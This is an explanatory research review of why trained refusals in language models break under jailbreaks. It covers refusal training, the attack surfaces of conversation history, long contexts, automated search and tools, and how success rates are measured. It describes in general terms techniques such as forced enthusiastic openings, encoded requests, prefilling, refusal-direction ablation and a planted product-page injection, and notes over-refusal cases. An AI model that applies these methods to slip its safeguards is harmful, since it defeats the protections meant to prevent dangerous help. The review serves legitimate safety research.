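# Why Trained Refusals in Language Models Break Under Adaptive Prompting, and How This Differs Between Attack Surfaces

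## Refusal training, attack surfaces and how a break is measured

Developers train large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse some requests, like those for help making a weapon or breaking into someone else's computer. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to comply anyway. Testers at the UK government's AI Security Institute had found a widely applicable jailbreak for every system they had examined, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025.

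Many people who get past a refusal do so by reading it, changing something and trying again, or by having a program do this for them. They can work through the earlier turns of a conversation, very long inputs, automated searches for a wording that succeeds, or the external tools that a model can operate. Why trained refusals fail under these attempts is a separate question from whether they fail for the same reasons on each route, and answering either requires some background.

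### How a model learns to refuse

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software around it picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again. The same prompt can therefore produce a refusal on one try and an answer on the next. The context window is the longest run of tokens that the model can take into account at once. The operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), earlier turns, pasted documents, output from other programs, and the answer so far must all fit within it. Each layer of the network turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations. Activations change with every input, while the weights, a much larger set of numbers, stay fixed after training.

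Language models are first trained to predict the next token across a huge quantity of text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that this objective differs from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. After this stage, a model has absorbed plenty of dangerous material and has no particular disposition to withhold it.

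OpenAI's remedy had three steps. Contractors first wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained the language model on them. Contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning on further prompts to make answers with a high predicted ranking more likely. If the people ranking the answers prefer a polite refusal to a harmful answer, refusals earn a higher reward and the language model produces more of them.

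Human labels are slow to collect. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced the human labels for harm with roughly ten written principles. A model answered a harmful prompt, criticised its own answer in the light of a principle and rewrote it, and then trained on the rewrites. Next, a model compared pairs of answers under the principles, and those comparisons took the place of human rankings of harmlessness. (Human rankings of helpfulness stayed.)

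In both methods the model never sees the rules themselves and has to infer them from examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes an alternative for models that reason in text before answering. The training examples contain reasoning that refers to the company's safety policy, so the model learns what the policy says and can reason about it when a request arrives. It takes experiments to find out how deeply any of this training changes a model, and some of the evidence points to shallow alignment, in which training mainly changes the first few tokens of the response.

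Refusal training can also cause over-refusal, where a model declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported an early form of this. Crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful inputs, and the resulting assistant often refused controversial questions and could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation after an objectionable one. A model that refuses everything would resist every jailbreak, so a robustness figure means little without a figure for over-refusal. OpenAI reported the two together for its o1 model.

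More recently the target itself has moved. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, argue that a comply-or-refuse boundary is brittle because it turns on the intent that a prompt seems to express. They gave OpenAI's o3 two wordings of one technical question about pyrotechnics. The model answered the neutral wording in full and refused the more suspicious one, though both asked for the same information. For GPT-5 they scored the output instead, with a reward of

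r = h × s,

where h is helpfulness and s is compliance with the safety policy, each between 0 and 1. A seriously unsafe answer earns nothing however helpful it is, while a safe but general answer can still earn something. Models with this training still refuse openly malicious requests, but they also give many partial answers, which are awkward to file under either "refused" or "complied".

### The refusal layer and the safeguards around it

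The refusal layer is the disposition that this training leaves in the model itself. External safeguards are separate systems that screen the model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic's August 2026 post on the biology safeguards of Claude Fable 5 describes the classifiers as smaller automated AI systems that detect requests or outputs in a protected area. When one fires, the request goes to a less capable model, Opus 5. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote about preparing its Astra model for release and listed trained refusals, system-level classifiers, and offline detection and disruption of abusers as distinct layers.

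External safeguards can also over-refuse, for example when a classifier diverts a legitimate biologist. According to early company data quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, more than 95% of Fable sessions had no diversion.

Someone who tests a deployed product usually cannot tell whether the model, a filter or both prevented a harmful answer. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) say that *AI Security Leaderboard*, a test of flagship models by the research organisation FAR.AI, measures a provider's defences and safety training together. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026), which covers 79 models, counts a block by the provider as a refusal, so a low attack success rate there may partly reflect the provider's filters.

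The boundary is also less clear than the definitions suggest. A system prompt is neither training nor a filter, yet Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the developer interface without a system prompt. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can apply a more conservative refusal boundary to users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. Two testers with different accounts might therefore get different refusals from the same weights.

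The cleanest way to study the refusal layer alone is to run a model with public weights on one's own computer, with no other safeguards. However, such models are often smaller or older than the ones most people use.

### Four attack surfaces

An attack surface is a part of the model's input or setting that an attacker can influence. Harmless examples show how each of the four surfaces works.

- **Conversation history.** A user spends ten turns having the model answer as a gruff sea captain. The eleventh answer will probably come in the same voice, though the eleventh message does not ask for it. Through a developer interface an attacker can also invent the history, including the model's own supposed replies.
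- **Long contexts.** A user pastes in two hundred questions, each with a rhyming answer, and adds one more question. The model is likely to rhyme. Length matters separately from example, because an instruction near the start may carry less weight after a few hundred pages.
- **Automated search.** A program tries hundreds of wordings of a request for a limerick, scores the results and keeps the best wording. Strictly this is a way of working and not a place in the input. What it exploits is the freedom to reword a prompt and to try again.
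- **External tools.** A user asks an assistant to clear up a double booking, and the assistant calls a calendar program and moves the meeting. This is a tool-mediated request: the model carries it out by an action, and the text of its reply may amount to "done".

The surfaces combine freely. A search program can write a whole conversation, and the output of a tool can fill a long context.

Tools also expose models to indirect prompt injection, in which a third party plants instructions in material the model reads. The user is innocent, whereas in a jailbreak the user wants harmful help that the model is supposed to withhold. Suppose someone asks an assistant to compare toasters, and one product page contains a line telling AI systems to rank that toaster first. A model that obeys has wrongly given a third party's text the authority of an instruction. Ranking a toaster first is an acceptable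 request, so refusal training may never come into play. Timm and colleagues note that models sometimes treat tool definitions and tool results as more authoritative than the user's input, which makes this channel attractive for jailbreaks too. Still, success rates for injections and jailbreaks measure different failures, even where both involve tools.

### What the attacker knows and can change

An adaptive attack changes in response to the target's replies or to how its defence works, while a static attack stays as its designer wrote it. A static attack can still involve several turns or use AI. Timm and colleagues, who use "dynamic" for attacks that search iteratively against a live target, count a scripted follow-up message as static, along with a prompt that another model has rewritten without seeing the target's reply. They did not test dynamic methods because of the cost, but they note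 that such methods can be particularly effective against the most robust targets. Their reported failure to find a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol therefore applies only to static attacks.

An attacker's access to the model matters as much as persistence. An attacker with text access alone can send prompts and read replies. One who has the weights can also compute how each small change to a prompt would shift the probability of a given answer, inspect the activations, or alter the model itself. The UK AI Security Institute observes that basic techniques cheaply remove trained refusals from open-weight models, that whoever runs the model can switch off any additional monitoring, and that the developer cannot patch a copy it no longer hosts. A transfer attack is a middle case in which someone develops a prompt against one model and uses it on another.

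### How testers score a break

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR). In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out that published figures usually give the share of harmful requests on which the attack succeeded, although the name suggests the share of attacks that succeed, and that studies differ on how many tries each request gets.

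The difference can be very large. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examine a published comparison in which one method scored 89% and another 31% against the same Llama 2 model. The first method drew 392 responses per request and submitted the most promising to the judge. The second drew one. If a single try succeeds with probability p, and tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

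1 − (1 − p)^K.

With p at 1% and K at 392, that comes to 98%. They also sent 160 unaltered requests to another Llama 2 model 50 times each, relying only on repetition and high sampling randomness, and got at least one success on 83% of them. The requests came from an earlier study, and some were hardly harmful, such as one asking for tips on using adult dating apps.

Someone then has to decide what counts as compliance. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases, a purpose-built classifier or a general-purpose model with grading instructions, and standards vary. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) used a five-level scale from explicit refusal to full compliance and counted level three, partial help with significant caveats, as harmful. Responses with factual errors could still count as harmful. Timm and colleagues required a response to be substantially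 compliant, relevant to the original goal, and to contain at least half of the harmful elements on a prepared list. A hedged, incomplete answer could easily count as compliance under the first standard but not the second. Neither standard establishes that the answer would work, and the UK AI Security Institute warns that compliance may not indicate risk, because it does not capture whether the information is accurate or usable by a novice.

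Judges also make mistakes, and the mistakes do not cancel out. If α is the true success rate, the rate that a judge reports will on average be

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two systems that both have a true rate of 50%, under a judge that is 80% accurate on each. The reported rates come out at 60% and 46%, purely because the judge errs in different directions on the two. Repeated tries make this worse, since each one is another chance for a false positive. The problem is a practical one: Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, obtained very different success rates from four judges reading the same 596 responses.

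A universal jailbreak is one reusable attack that works on most harmful requests in a domain, so its definition also needs a threshold. Timm and colleagues set the threshold at 75% of the 72 requests in a domain.

A hypothetical example shows how much these choices can change a result. A tester gives a model four harmful requests, five times each, and keeps all 20 responses. A lenient judge counts any response that is not a refusal as a break, while a strict judge counts only answers with usable detail.

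| Request | First try, lenient judge | First try, strict judge | Five tries, lenient judge | Five tries, strict judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| B | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| C | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| D | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Share of attempts that succeed | 25% | 0% | 40% | 20% |
| Share of requests with at least one success | 25% | 0% | 75% | 50% |

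Every percentage in the table is a correct attack success rate for the same model. Suppose an external filter, rather than the model, blocked all five attempts at request D. A tester measuring the whole product would keep D in the count, but one measuring the refusal layer might reasonably leave it out, which would raise the lenient judge's rate from 75% to 100%.

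## Theoretical arguments that trained refusals can be bypassed

Developers patch jailbreaks as they find them, but a patch for one wording may not stop the next. Several groups have argued that this will continue because current training leaves predictable kinds of weaknesses. Some of their arguments are informal. Others are theorems proved for a simplified picture of a language model, so their relevance to real models depends on how accurate that picture is.

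### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two reasons why trained refusals fail, and later papers still use them. The first is competing objectives. Developers train one model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. The second is mismatched generalisation. Safety training covers a narrower range of inputs than the training that gives a model its abilities, so a model may understand a request in a form it never learned to refuse.

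A user can create competing objectives by asking for harmful help and telling the model to open its reply with an enthusiastic phrase. Training penalises models for refusing harmless instructions, such as the one about the opening, so the model writes the phrase. Refusals rarely follow such a phrase in ordinary text, so next-token prediction then favours an answer. Wei and colleagues tested this on 32 harmful requests adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's testing. GPT-4 complied with 3% of the unaltered requests, 6% when told to open with a plain greeting, and 22% when told to open with an enthusiastic phrase.

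The test of mismatched generalisation used encoded requests. GPT-4 could read the encoding and complied with 34% of the requests. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with only 3%, mostly because it could not understand them. GPT-4's greater ability made it less safe against this attack, although some role-play attacks worked better on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The strongest attacks combined several techniques, and one combination succeeded on 94% of the requests to GPT-4. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack, perhaps because Anthropic had trained it to, but at least one of the 28 attacks worked on it for each of the 32 requests. The models date from 2023 and are long out of date, but Wei and colleagues' argument about scale is not specific to models from that year. More data and larger models do not remove a conflict between training objectives, and each new ability is something else that safety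 training must cover. Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

One source of the conflict is the KL penalty, a term in reinforcement learning that discourages a model from drifting far from the earlier model it was trained from. Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, argue that this penalty keeps harmful answers possible, however improbable, because the earlier model could produce them. They changed the penalty so that, on harmful prompts, it kept the model close to how the earlier model would answer a safer version of the prompt. Across direct requests and ten attack methods, the average success rate on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, fell from 42% to 37%. The penalty seems to matter, but most of the successful attacks still worked after the change.

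Wei and colleagues could not see the weights or training data of the models they tested, and they describe their confirmation of the two causes as indirect. The causes are also broad enough to explain almost any jailbreak after the fact, so they are more useful when they yield predictions. *Jailbroken* predicts that scale will open new gaps. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) predicts that techniques a model resists individually should succeed in combination if the combination takes the input beyond what safety training covered.

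### The mixture argument

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, set out to prove that a bypass must exist. They treat the probabilities that a model assigns to text as a mixture of a badly behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved component P₊:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

The weight α is small in a well-trained model, but the argument assumes that it is above zero. A prompt then shifts the weights by Bayes' rule, in favour of whichever component was more likely to have produced the prompt:

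odds of P₋ after the prompt = α/(1 − α) × P₋(prompt)/P₊(prompt).

On a logarithmic scale the multiplication becomes addition, and each sentence adds its own amount of evidence, measured in nats. Half a nat multiplies the odds by e^0.5, or about 1.65.

If the bad component has a weight of 0.001, its odds start at 1 to 999. If each sentence of the prompt adds 0.5 nats of evidence in its favour, reaching even odds takes ln(999)/0.5 ≈ 13.8 sentences, so 14 are enough.

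| Sentences in the prompt | Weight of the bad component |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 1.2% |
| 10 | 13% |
| 14 | 52% |
| 20 | 96% |

The balance changes little for several sentences, then shifts quickly. Even if further training cuts the starting weight from one in a thousand to one in a million, the number of sentences needed only doubles, from 14 to 28.

The theorem itself concerns a behaviour score that runs from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). If the bad component's average score is at most γ, a negative number, whatever the prompt, and each sentence supplies at least β nats on average, then some prompt brings the average score of the model's next sentence below γ + ε. The length that guarantees this is

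(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

sentences, or 22 in the example if ε is 0.1. Wolf and colleagues also show that a protective system prompt raises the required length only in proportion to its own length. Generating 100 replies and keeping the best-behaved one adds ln(100)/β, about nine sentences here. But the guarantee covers only the next sentence. A rude or compliant next sentence is a long way from a complete and accurate set of harmful instructions.

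They tested the idea on Llama 2 13B, a chat model with public weights. Nobody knows how to extract a component from a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy to be disagreeable and used it as a stand-in for P₋. When they fed the original model text written by the copy, it became disagreeable after about three sentences, close to the length their fitted curve implied. Adding the default system prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. This is a fair check of the dynamics, but it tested a personality trait rather than refusal, and the prompts came from a model trained to display that trait.

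Any distribution can be written as a mixture of two, for instance by dividing the training text by source. It is harder to find one fixed α that works for texts of every length, because the equation implies that the model gives any text at least α times the probability that P₋ gives it. If safety training left a model one-hundredth as likely as P₋ to produce each further bad sentence, however many came before, the ratio would be one in a million after three sentences and would keep falling. No fixed α would then fit, and adding more bad text would never make the model behave like P₋.

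Real refusal training seems not to remove the harmful component of a model's behaviour entirely. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) fitted a formula that treats a model as a mixture of behaviours to Llama 3.1 8B before and after its instruction and safety training. The training had lowered the starting probability of harmful behaviour but not how readily the model picked that behaviour up from examples in the prompt. In small models trained from scratch for the study, light fine-tuning likewise changed mostly the starting probabilities. Enough fine-tuning could suppress an unwanted task, though larger models needed more. The persistence of a harmful component is therefore an empirical finding about current training, not a logical necessity.

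The good fit is also weaker evidence than it seems, because three other formulas not based on a mixture fit the full data from the synthetic tasks about equally well. The Bayesian formula did better only when Arora and colleagues fitted the first 5% of each curve and predicted the rest.

The assumption that every example adds the same amount of evidence is less well supported. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples of answers from a persona, such as a narcissist, and measured how likely it was to answer the next question in character. The log-odds rose with the number of examples N as N^(1−a), with a between 0 and 1, so later examples counted for less. The model still switched persona fairly suddenly, and their Bayesian formula predicted held-out probabilities with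 a correlation of 0.98.

If a were 0.5 and the first sentence still supplied 0.5 nats, the example would need about 191 sentences instead of 14. A bypass would still exist, and an extension of Wolf and colleagues' proof covers this case. But no bypass would exist if the total evidence levelled off. For example, if each sentence supplied half as much evidence as the one before, the total would never exceed 1 nat, and the bad component's weight would stay below 0.3% however long the prompt was.

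### Refusal-escape directions

*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (Chen, Liu and Cao, 2026) starts from how a network computes its probabilities, which the mixture argument leaves out. It examines what allows a change in the input to affect refusal without changing its harmful meaning.

They represent a prompt as a matrix X, which holds the list of numbers that stands for each token at the network's input. Y is a direction in the final activations that separates answering from refusing. J(X) contains the derivatives of those activations with respect to the input, so J(X)ᵀY is the small change in X that pushes most strongly towards an answer. Finally, U(X) is the set of directions in which a small change would alter the model's interpretation of the request as harmful. The refusal-escape direction is what remains of the push after subtracting the part that lies in U(X):

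R(X) = J(X)ᵀY − (projection of J(X)ᵀY onto U(X)).

To a first approximation, small changes that preserve the harmful meaning affect refusal only if R(X) is not zero. In that case, many such changes could add up to a jailbreak.

Chen and colleagues prove that R(X) is exactly the sum of contributions from the network's operations, plus one more term called the terminal source. The operations are attention, which moves information between tokens; the feed-forward layers; normalisation, which rescales activations; and residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The terminal source is the part of Y that the harmful meaning does not account for at the last layer. Roughly, it measures how much the final choice between answering and refusing depends on something other than recognised harm.

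The trade-off between safety and usefulness comes from trying to make R(X) zero throughout a region of harmful inputs. The contributions from normalisation, residual connections and the terminal source are zero only under restrictive conditions, so the attention and feed-forward layers would have to cancel them around harmful inputs while still producing good answers to harmless ones. Within a suitable region, the functions involved are analytic, meaning that a power series describes them around each point. If two analytic functions agree on any small open part of a connected region, they agree throughout that region. So if cancellation and useful answers require different functions, no setting of the weights can achieve both exactly.

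The theorem covers only the complete elimination of escape directions, which limits it considerably. An analytic function can be very close to zero in one place and large in another, so the theorem does not rule out a useful model with almost no escape directions. Chen and colleagues accept that partial suppression may be enough in practice, and they do not prove that the two required functions differ in any particular model.

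Their experiments used 100 pairs of prompts for each combination of five open models and five attack methods. Each pair consisted of a refused prompt and its successful jailbreak. They drew a straight line between the two inputs and measured what shifted the model towards answering along that line. The refusal-escape direction accounted for nearly all of the shift, and the terminal source was the most consistent contributor. Many points within the first 5% of the line produced a jailbreak, but these points lie between real tokens, so nobody could type them.

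It is hard to know how much weight to give these measurements. Chen and colleagues used whatever drove refusal at the original prompt as a proxy for harmful meaning. The escape direction is therefore zero at that prompt by construction, and the proxy has no entries at the positions where a longer jailbreak prompt adds tokens. As a result, a large share for the escape direction is nearly guaranteed for attacks that work mainly by adding text. Chen and colleagues did not include failed attacks for comparison or test whether suppressing the direction prevents jailbreaks, and they list both as future work.

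### Refusal and harmful reachability

A model that refuses once may answer on the next try. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, define the harmful reachability of a prompt x as the total probability of all the harmful continuations that the model could produce from it:

H_L(x) = sum of p(y | x) over every continuation y of L tokens that the judge counts as harmful.

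With a reachability of 0.2, a model would give a harmful answer one time in five and refuse or otherwise answer harmlessly the rest of the time. But a test that always takes the most probable next token could record a refusal every time. The size of the reachability matters more than whether it is zero, because a language model normally gives every token some probability and so reachability is almost never exactly zero.

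The full sum has too many terms to compute, so Kapoor and colleagues kept no more than the two most likely tokens at each of eight steps, which gives up to 256 continuations. They treated everything they discarded as unknown. They applied this method to 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, first unaltered and then in 18 fixed jailbreak templates, and took the highest reachability that any template produced.

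| Model | Success rate, unaltered, likeliest tokens only | Reachability, unaltered | Requests on which any template succeeded | Highest reachability with templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 0.002 | 76.7% | 0.144 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% | 0.004 | 100% | 0.906 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 0.004 | 100% | 0.907 |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0.211 | 100% | 0.782 |

All four models look equally safe in the first column. Mistral-7B has by far the most harmful probability behind its refusals, but the two Qwen models overtake it when templates are used. So low reachability at one prompt seems to be a poor guide to reachability at nearby prompts. Kapoor and colleagues therefore also define a measure for attackers who revise their prompts, which is the highest reachability among all prompts tried within a given budget. By definition, it cannot fall as the budget grows.

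They checked the measure by drawing 100 full responses for each of 540 pairs of request and template, and having a separate classifier judge them. Prompts with higher reachability produced harmful responses more often, with rank correlations between 0.53 and 0.73 depending on the model. The measure is useful but far from perfect, as expected when it covers only the first eight tokens of an answer. It probably reflects whether a reply begins to comply more than whether the finished reply contains usable harmful content.

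### What the theory predicts for each surface

In a conversation, the model's own replies become part of the prompt for the next turn, so under the mixture argument every refusal counts as evidence for the well-behaved component. Wolf and colleagues prove that an attacker in a conversation needs extra text to outweigh those replies. Persisting after a refusal should therefore work worse than starting again, and a history of compliant replies, real or invented, should help the attacker. *Speak Out of Turn* (2024) instead applies the two causes from *Jailbroken*: following instructions across turns is part of being helpful, and safety training at the time contained few multi-turn conversations. This explanation suggests that developers could reduce the weakness with better data, whereas the mixture argument suggests that better data would mostly postpone it.

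Long contexts let an attacker include more harmful examples, which serve as evidence for a harmful component. The theory predicts that as these examples accumulate, harmful behavior will increase slowly at first, then fairly suddenly, and then level off. It also predicts that after safety training, the sudden increase will require a longer prompt. Long but irrelevant text, such as railway timetables, would supply no such evidence, so if it weakened refusals, the theory would not explain why. One possible cause is a lack of long inputs during safety training.

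If a model trained to refuse harmful requests can still produce harmful output, automated search should help find prompts that elicit it. According to the work on refusal-escape directions, extra tokens give a search more ways to influence whether the model refuses. Neither result establishes how many attempts a search will need.

External tools are the attack surface with the least theory behind them. Wolf and colleagues score sentences and Kapoor and colleagues score text continuations, so neither result directly covers a model that takes a harmful action through a tool and then replies only "done". Mismatched generalisation suggests that refusal may not carry over to tool calls if developers teach it mainly through written answers. Wei and colleagues listed unusual output formats among the cases that safety training might not cover. Competing objectives could add to the problem if training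 rewards a model for completing tasks. Both predictions depend on the developer's training data, which outsiders rarely know, and a developer could make them less likely to hold by training on refusals of requests that involve tools.

### Existence and discovery

Proving that a bypass exists does not show an attacker how to find one. Wolf and colleagues build their prompts by sampling from the bad component, which an attacker does not have, although their experiment suggests that a fine-tuned copy of an open model can stand in for it. Su and colleagues' theorem, titled "Jailbreak is unavoidable", assumes an adversary who can find prompts that move the model's output a certain distance towards harmful answers, and the probability of success grows with that distance. The proof does not address how hard such prompts are to find, and Su and colleagues note that their framework may not fully account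 for multi-turn conversations.

The existence of a prompt that elicits harmful output can also be trivial. A prompt that contains a dangerous recipe and asks the model to repeat it may produce harmful output, but the attacker gains nothing because they already had the recipe.

Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, study the computational complexity of determining whether any prompt of limited length can make a model reveal protected content. Checking a proposed prompt is quick because it only requires running the model and inspecting the output. Deciding whether such a prompt exists is NP-complete, so no known method solves the problem quickly in every case. Certifying that none exists is co-NP-complete, which is the counterpart for proving that no solution exists. These are worst-case results, and the proofs use models specially constructed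 to encode logical puzzles, so ordinary chat models may be much easier to attack. By contrast, Feng and Stiller also cite cryptographic work on hidden triggers that exist in a model but that nobody can feasibly elicit under standard cryptographic assumptions.

Between those extremes, the effort a bypass takes has to be measured or modelled. *Escaping Alignment* (2026), for example, applies a trap model from physics to attacks that make many attempts and need only one to succeed. Defenders face the same difficulty when they look for bypasses to rule them out. Feng and Stiller planted secrets in models and recorded the response to each of 4,096 prompts, so they knew exactly which ones revealed the secret. In 30 cases, at least one prompt did. An auditor who tried 256 of the prompts at random would, on average, have found no leak in 41% of those cases.

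## Experiments on how models represent and produce refusals

Anyone who has a model's weights can examine its internal computation while it refuses, change part of that computation, and test whether it still refuses. Most such experiments use open chat models with between 1 and 72 billion weights (the number in a name such as Llama-2-7B), which are probably much smaller than the leading commercial models. Two results from 2024 shaped the field, though later work has qualified both. The first was that refusal training mostly affects the opening words of a reply, and the second was that a single direction in a model's activations largely controls whether it refuses.

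### The first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared chat models with their base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no safety training. They took 330 harmful requests, got a harmful answer to each from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo, and fed the requests and answers to both versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. At each position k in the answer, they measured how much the two versions disagreed about the next token, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

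D_k = sum over tokens v of p_aligned(v | x, y_<k) × ln [ p_aligned(v | x, y_<k) / p_base(v | x, y_<k) ].

Here x is the request and y_<k is the part of the harmful answer before position k. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, one that begins a refusal and one that begins an answer. If the refusal token has a probability of 99% under the aligned model and 10% under the base model, the divergence is about 2.2 nats. If the probabilities are 48% and 50%, it is less than 0.001 nats.

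In both model pairs, the divergence was high over the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. Once a harmful answer had begun, the chat model predicted much the same continuation as a model with no safety training.

Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96% of its replies to these requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Conversely, when Qi and colleagues made the base version start its replies with a refusal phrase, the share of harmful replies fell from 69% to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. For the base version of Gemma-7B, it fell from 85% to between 1% and 14%. People who write "I apologize, but I cannot" rarely go on to help, and base models learn that pattern from ordinary text. Safety training can therefore make a model look mostly safe by making a few opening phrases more likely.

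Anyone who runs a model can also write the start of its answer and let the model continue, a technique called prefilling. Qi and colleagues supplied the first few tokens of harmful answers and had GPT-4 judge what followed. They then fine-tuned the chat model on ordinary harmless examples and 256 "recovery examples", in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal, and repeated the test.

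| Harmful tokens supplied | Success rate, Llama-2-7B-Chat | Success rate after recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The retraining also helped against an attack it did not imitate, an automated search for text to append to the request. This attack succeeded on 36.5% of the requests before retraining and 18.4% after. Because these searches usually aim to make the model begin with an agreeable phrase, the drop is decent evidence that shallow alignment contributes to such attacks, though it leaves about half of the original success rate unexplained. An attacker with only text access can ask the model to begin with a particular phrase, as Wei and colleagues did with GPT-4, but cannot force it to.

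Qi and colleagues attribute the fact that training on whole refusals changes only their beginnings to the data. People do not naturally write examples that start to comply and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces the harmful beginnings that training would penalize.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds a mathematical reason why refusal training mostly affects the first few tokens. Training changes a model most where its predictions are poor. Given the first few words of a refusal, the base model predicts the rest fairly well, so training on the later tokens changes it little. Lyu and colleagues prove this for supervised fine-tuning and a common form of preference training, but the proof assumes that the later tokens are nearly certain and describes the gradient only at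 the start of training. In real Llama models, the probabilities rise sharply after the first few positions but don't approach certainty. Lyu and colleagues argue that values around 0.5 are high for open-ended text, and they treat the result as support for a weaker version of the assumption.

Their account also predicts that if models tend to continue in the direction of the recent text, a harmful passage should be able to redirect a reply at any point, not just at the start. Lyu and colleagues inserted a short harmful span at a random place inside a refusal, and the model often continued from the span, even after a long stretch of refusing. Protecting more of the opening would therefore not be enough to prevent this.

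The shallow pattern depends on how a model is trained. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to write an assessment of the conversation before it decides whether to answer. The divergence between the aligned and unaligned versions is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision, and then fades. Spreading the divergence out removes the weak point at the first token, but the fading suggests that a model pushed past the decision might have little protection left.

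### The refusal direction

The second result comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran each of 13 open chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, recorded the activations, and subtracted one average from the other:

r = mean activation on harmful instructions − mean activation on harmless instructions.

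They computed r at every layer and at each of the formatting tokens that come between the user's message and the reply, then kept the version that worked best on a separate set of instructions. To remove the direction, they subtracted from each activation x its component along r, at all layers and all tokens:

x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂,

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. To add the direction, they simply added r to the activations at one layer.

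In a simplified example, an activation has two numbers instead of thousands. If activations average (3, 1) for harmful instructions and (1, 1) for harmless ones, the difference r is (2, 0). Removing the direction of r from an activation of (2.5, 4) gives (0, 4), so whatever the second number represents doesn't change.

The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests. With the direction removed, they mostly stopped refusing and produced unsafe answers. With the direction added, they refused harmless requests too. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction barely changed scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, but it consistently lowered scores on TruthfulQA, which includes questions about misinformation and conspiracy theories.

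The effect was less uniform on a second set of 159 requests. With the default system prompt, removing the direction gave an attack success rate of 79% for Qwen 7B, 23% for Llama-2 7B and 4% for Llama-2 70B. Without the system prompt, the rates for the two Llama-2 models were 80% and 63%. Something other than this direction was evidently helping the Llama-2 models to refuse. In a later replication, *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), removing the direction cut the refusal rate on harmful requests from 68% to 20%.

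In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for other directions that cause refusal when added, stop it when removed, and otherwise leave answers to harmless requests unchanged. They searched by gradient descent rather than by averaging activations, and found cones of such directions. A cone is the set of all combinations of a few perpendicular directions with non-negative weights. Every model they tested had cones of up to five dimensions, and within the Qwen 2.5 family, larger models supported higher-dimensional cones.

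Perpendicular directions can still belong to one mechanism. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one direction, a perpendicular one often weakened in later layers. They therefore searched for directions whose removal left the others unchanged throughout the network, and found several. Removing any one of these bypassed refusal less reliably than removing the original direction, but in Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more together worked better, as one would expect if they control partly separate mechanisms. However, every search aimed at the same target answers, which came from models altered with the original direction. This weakens the evidence, as the paper partly acknowledges.

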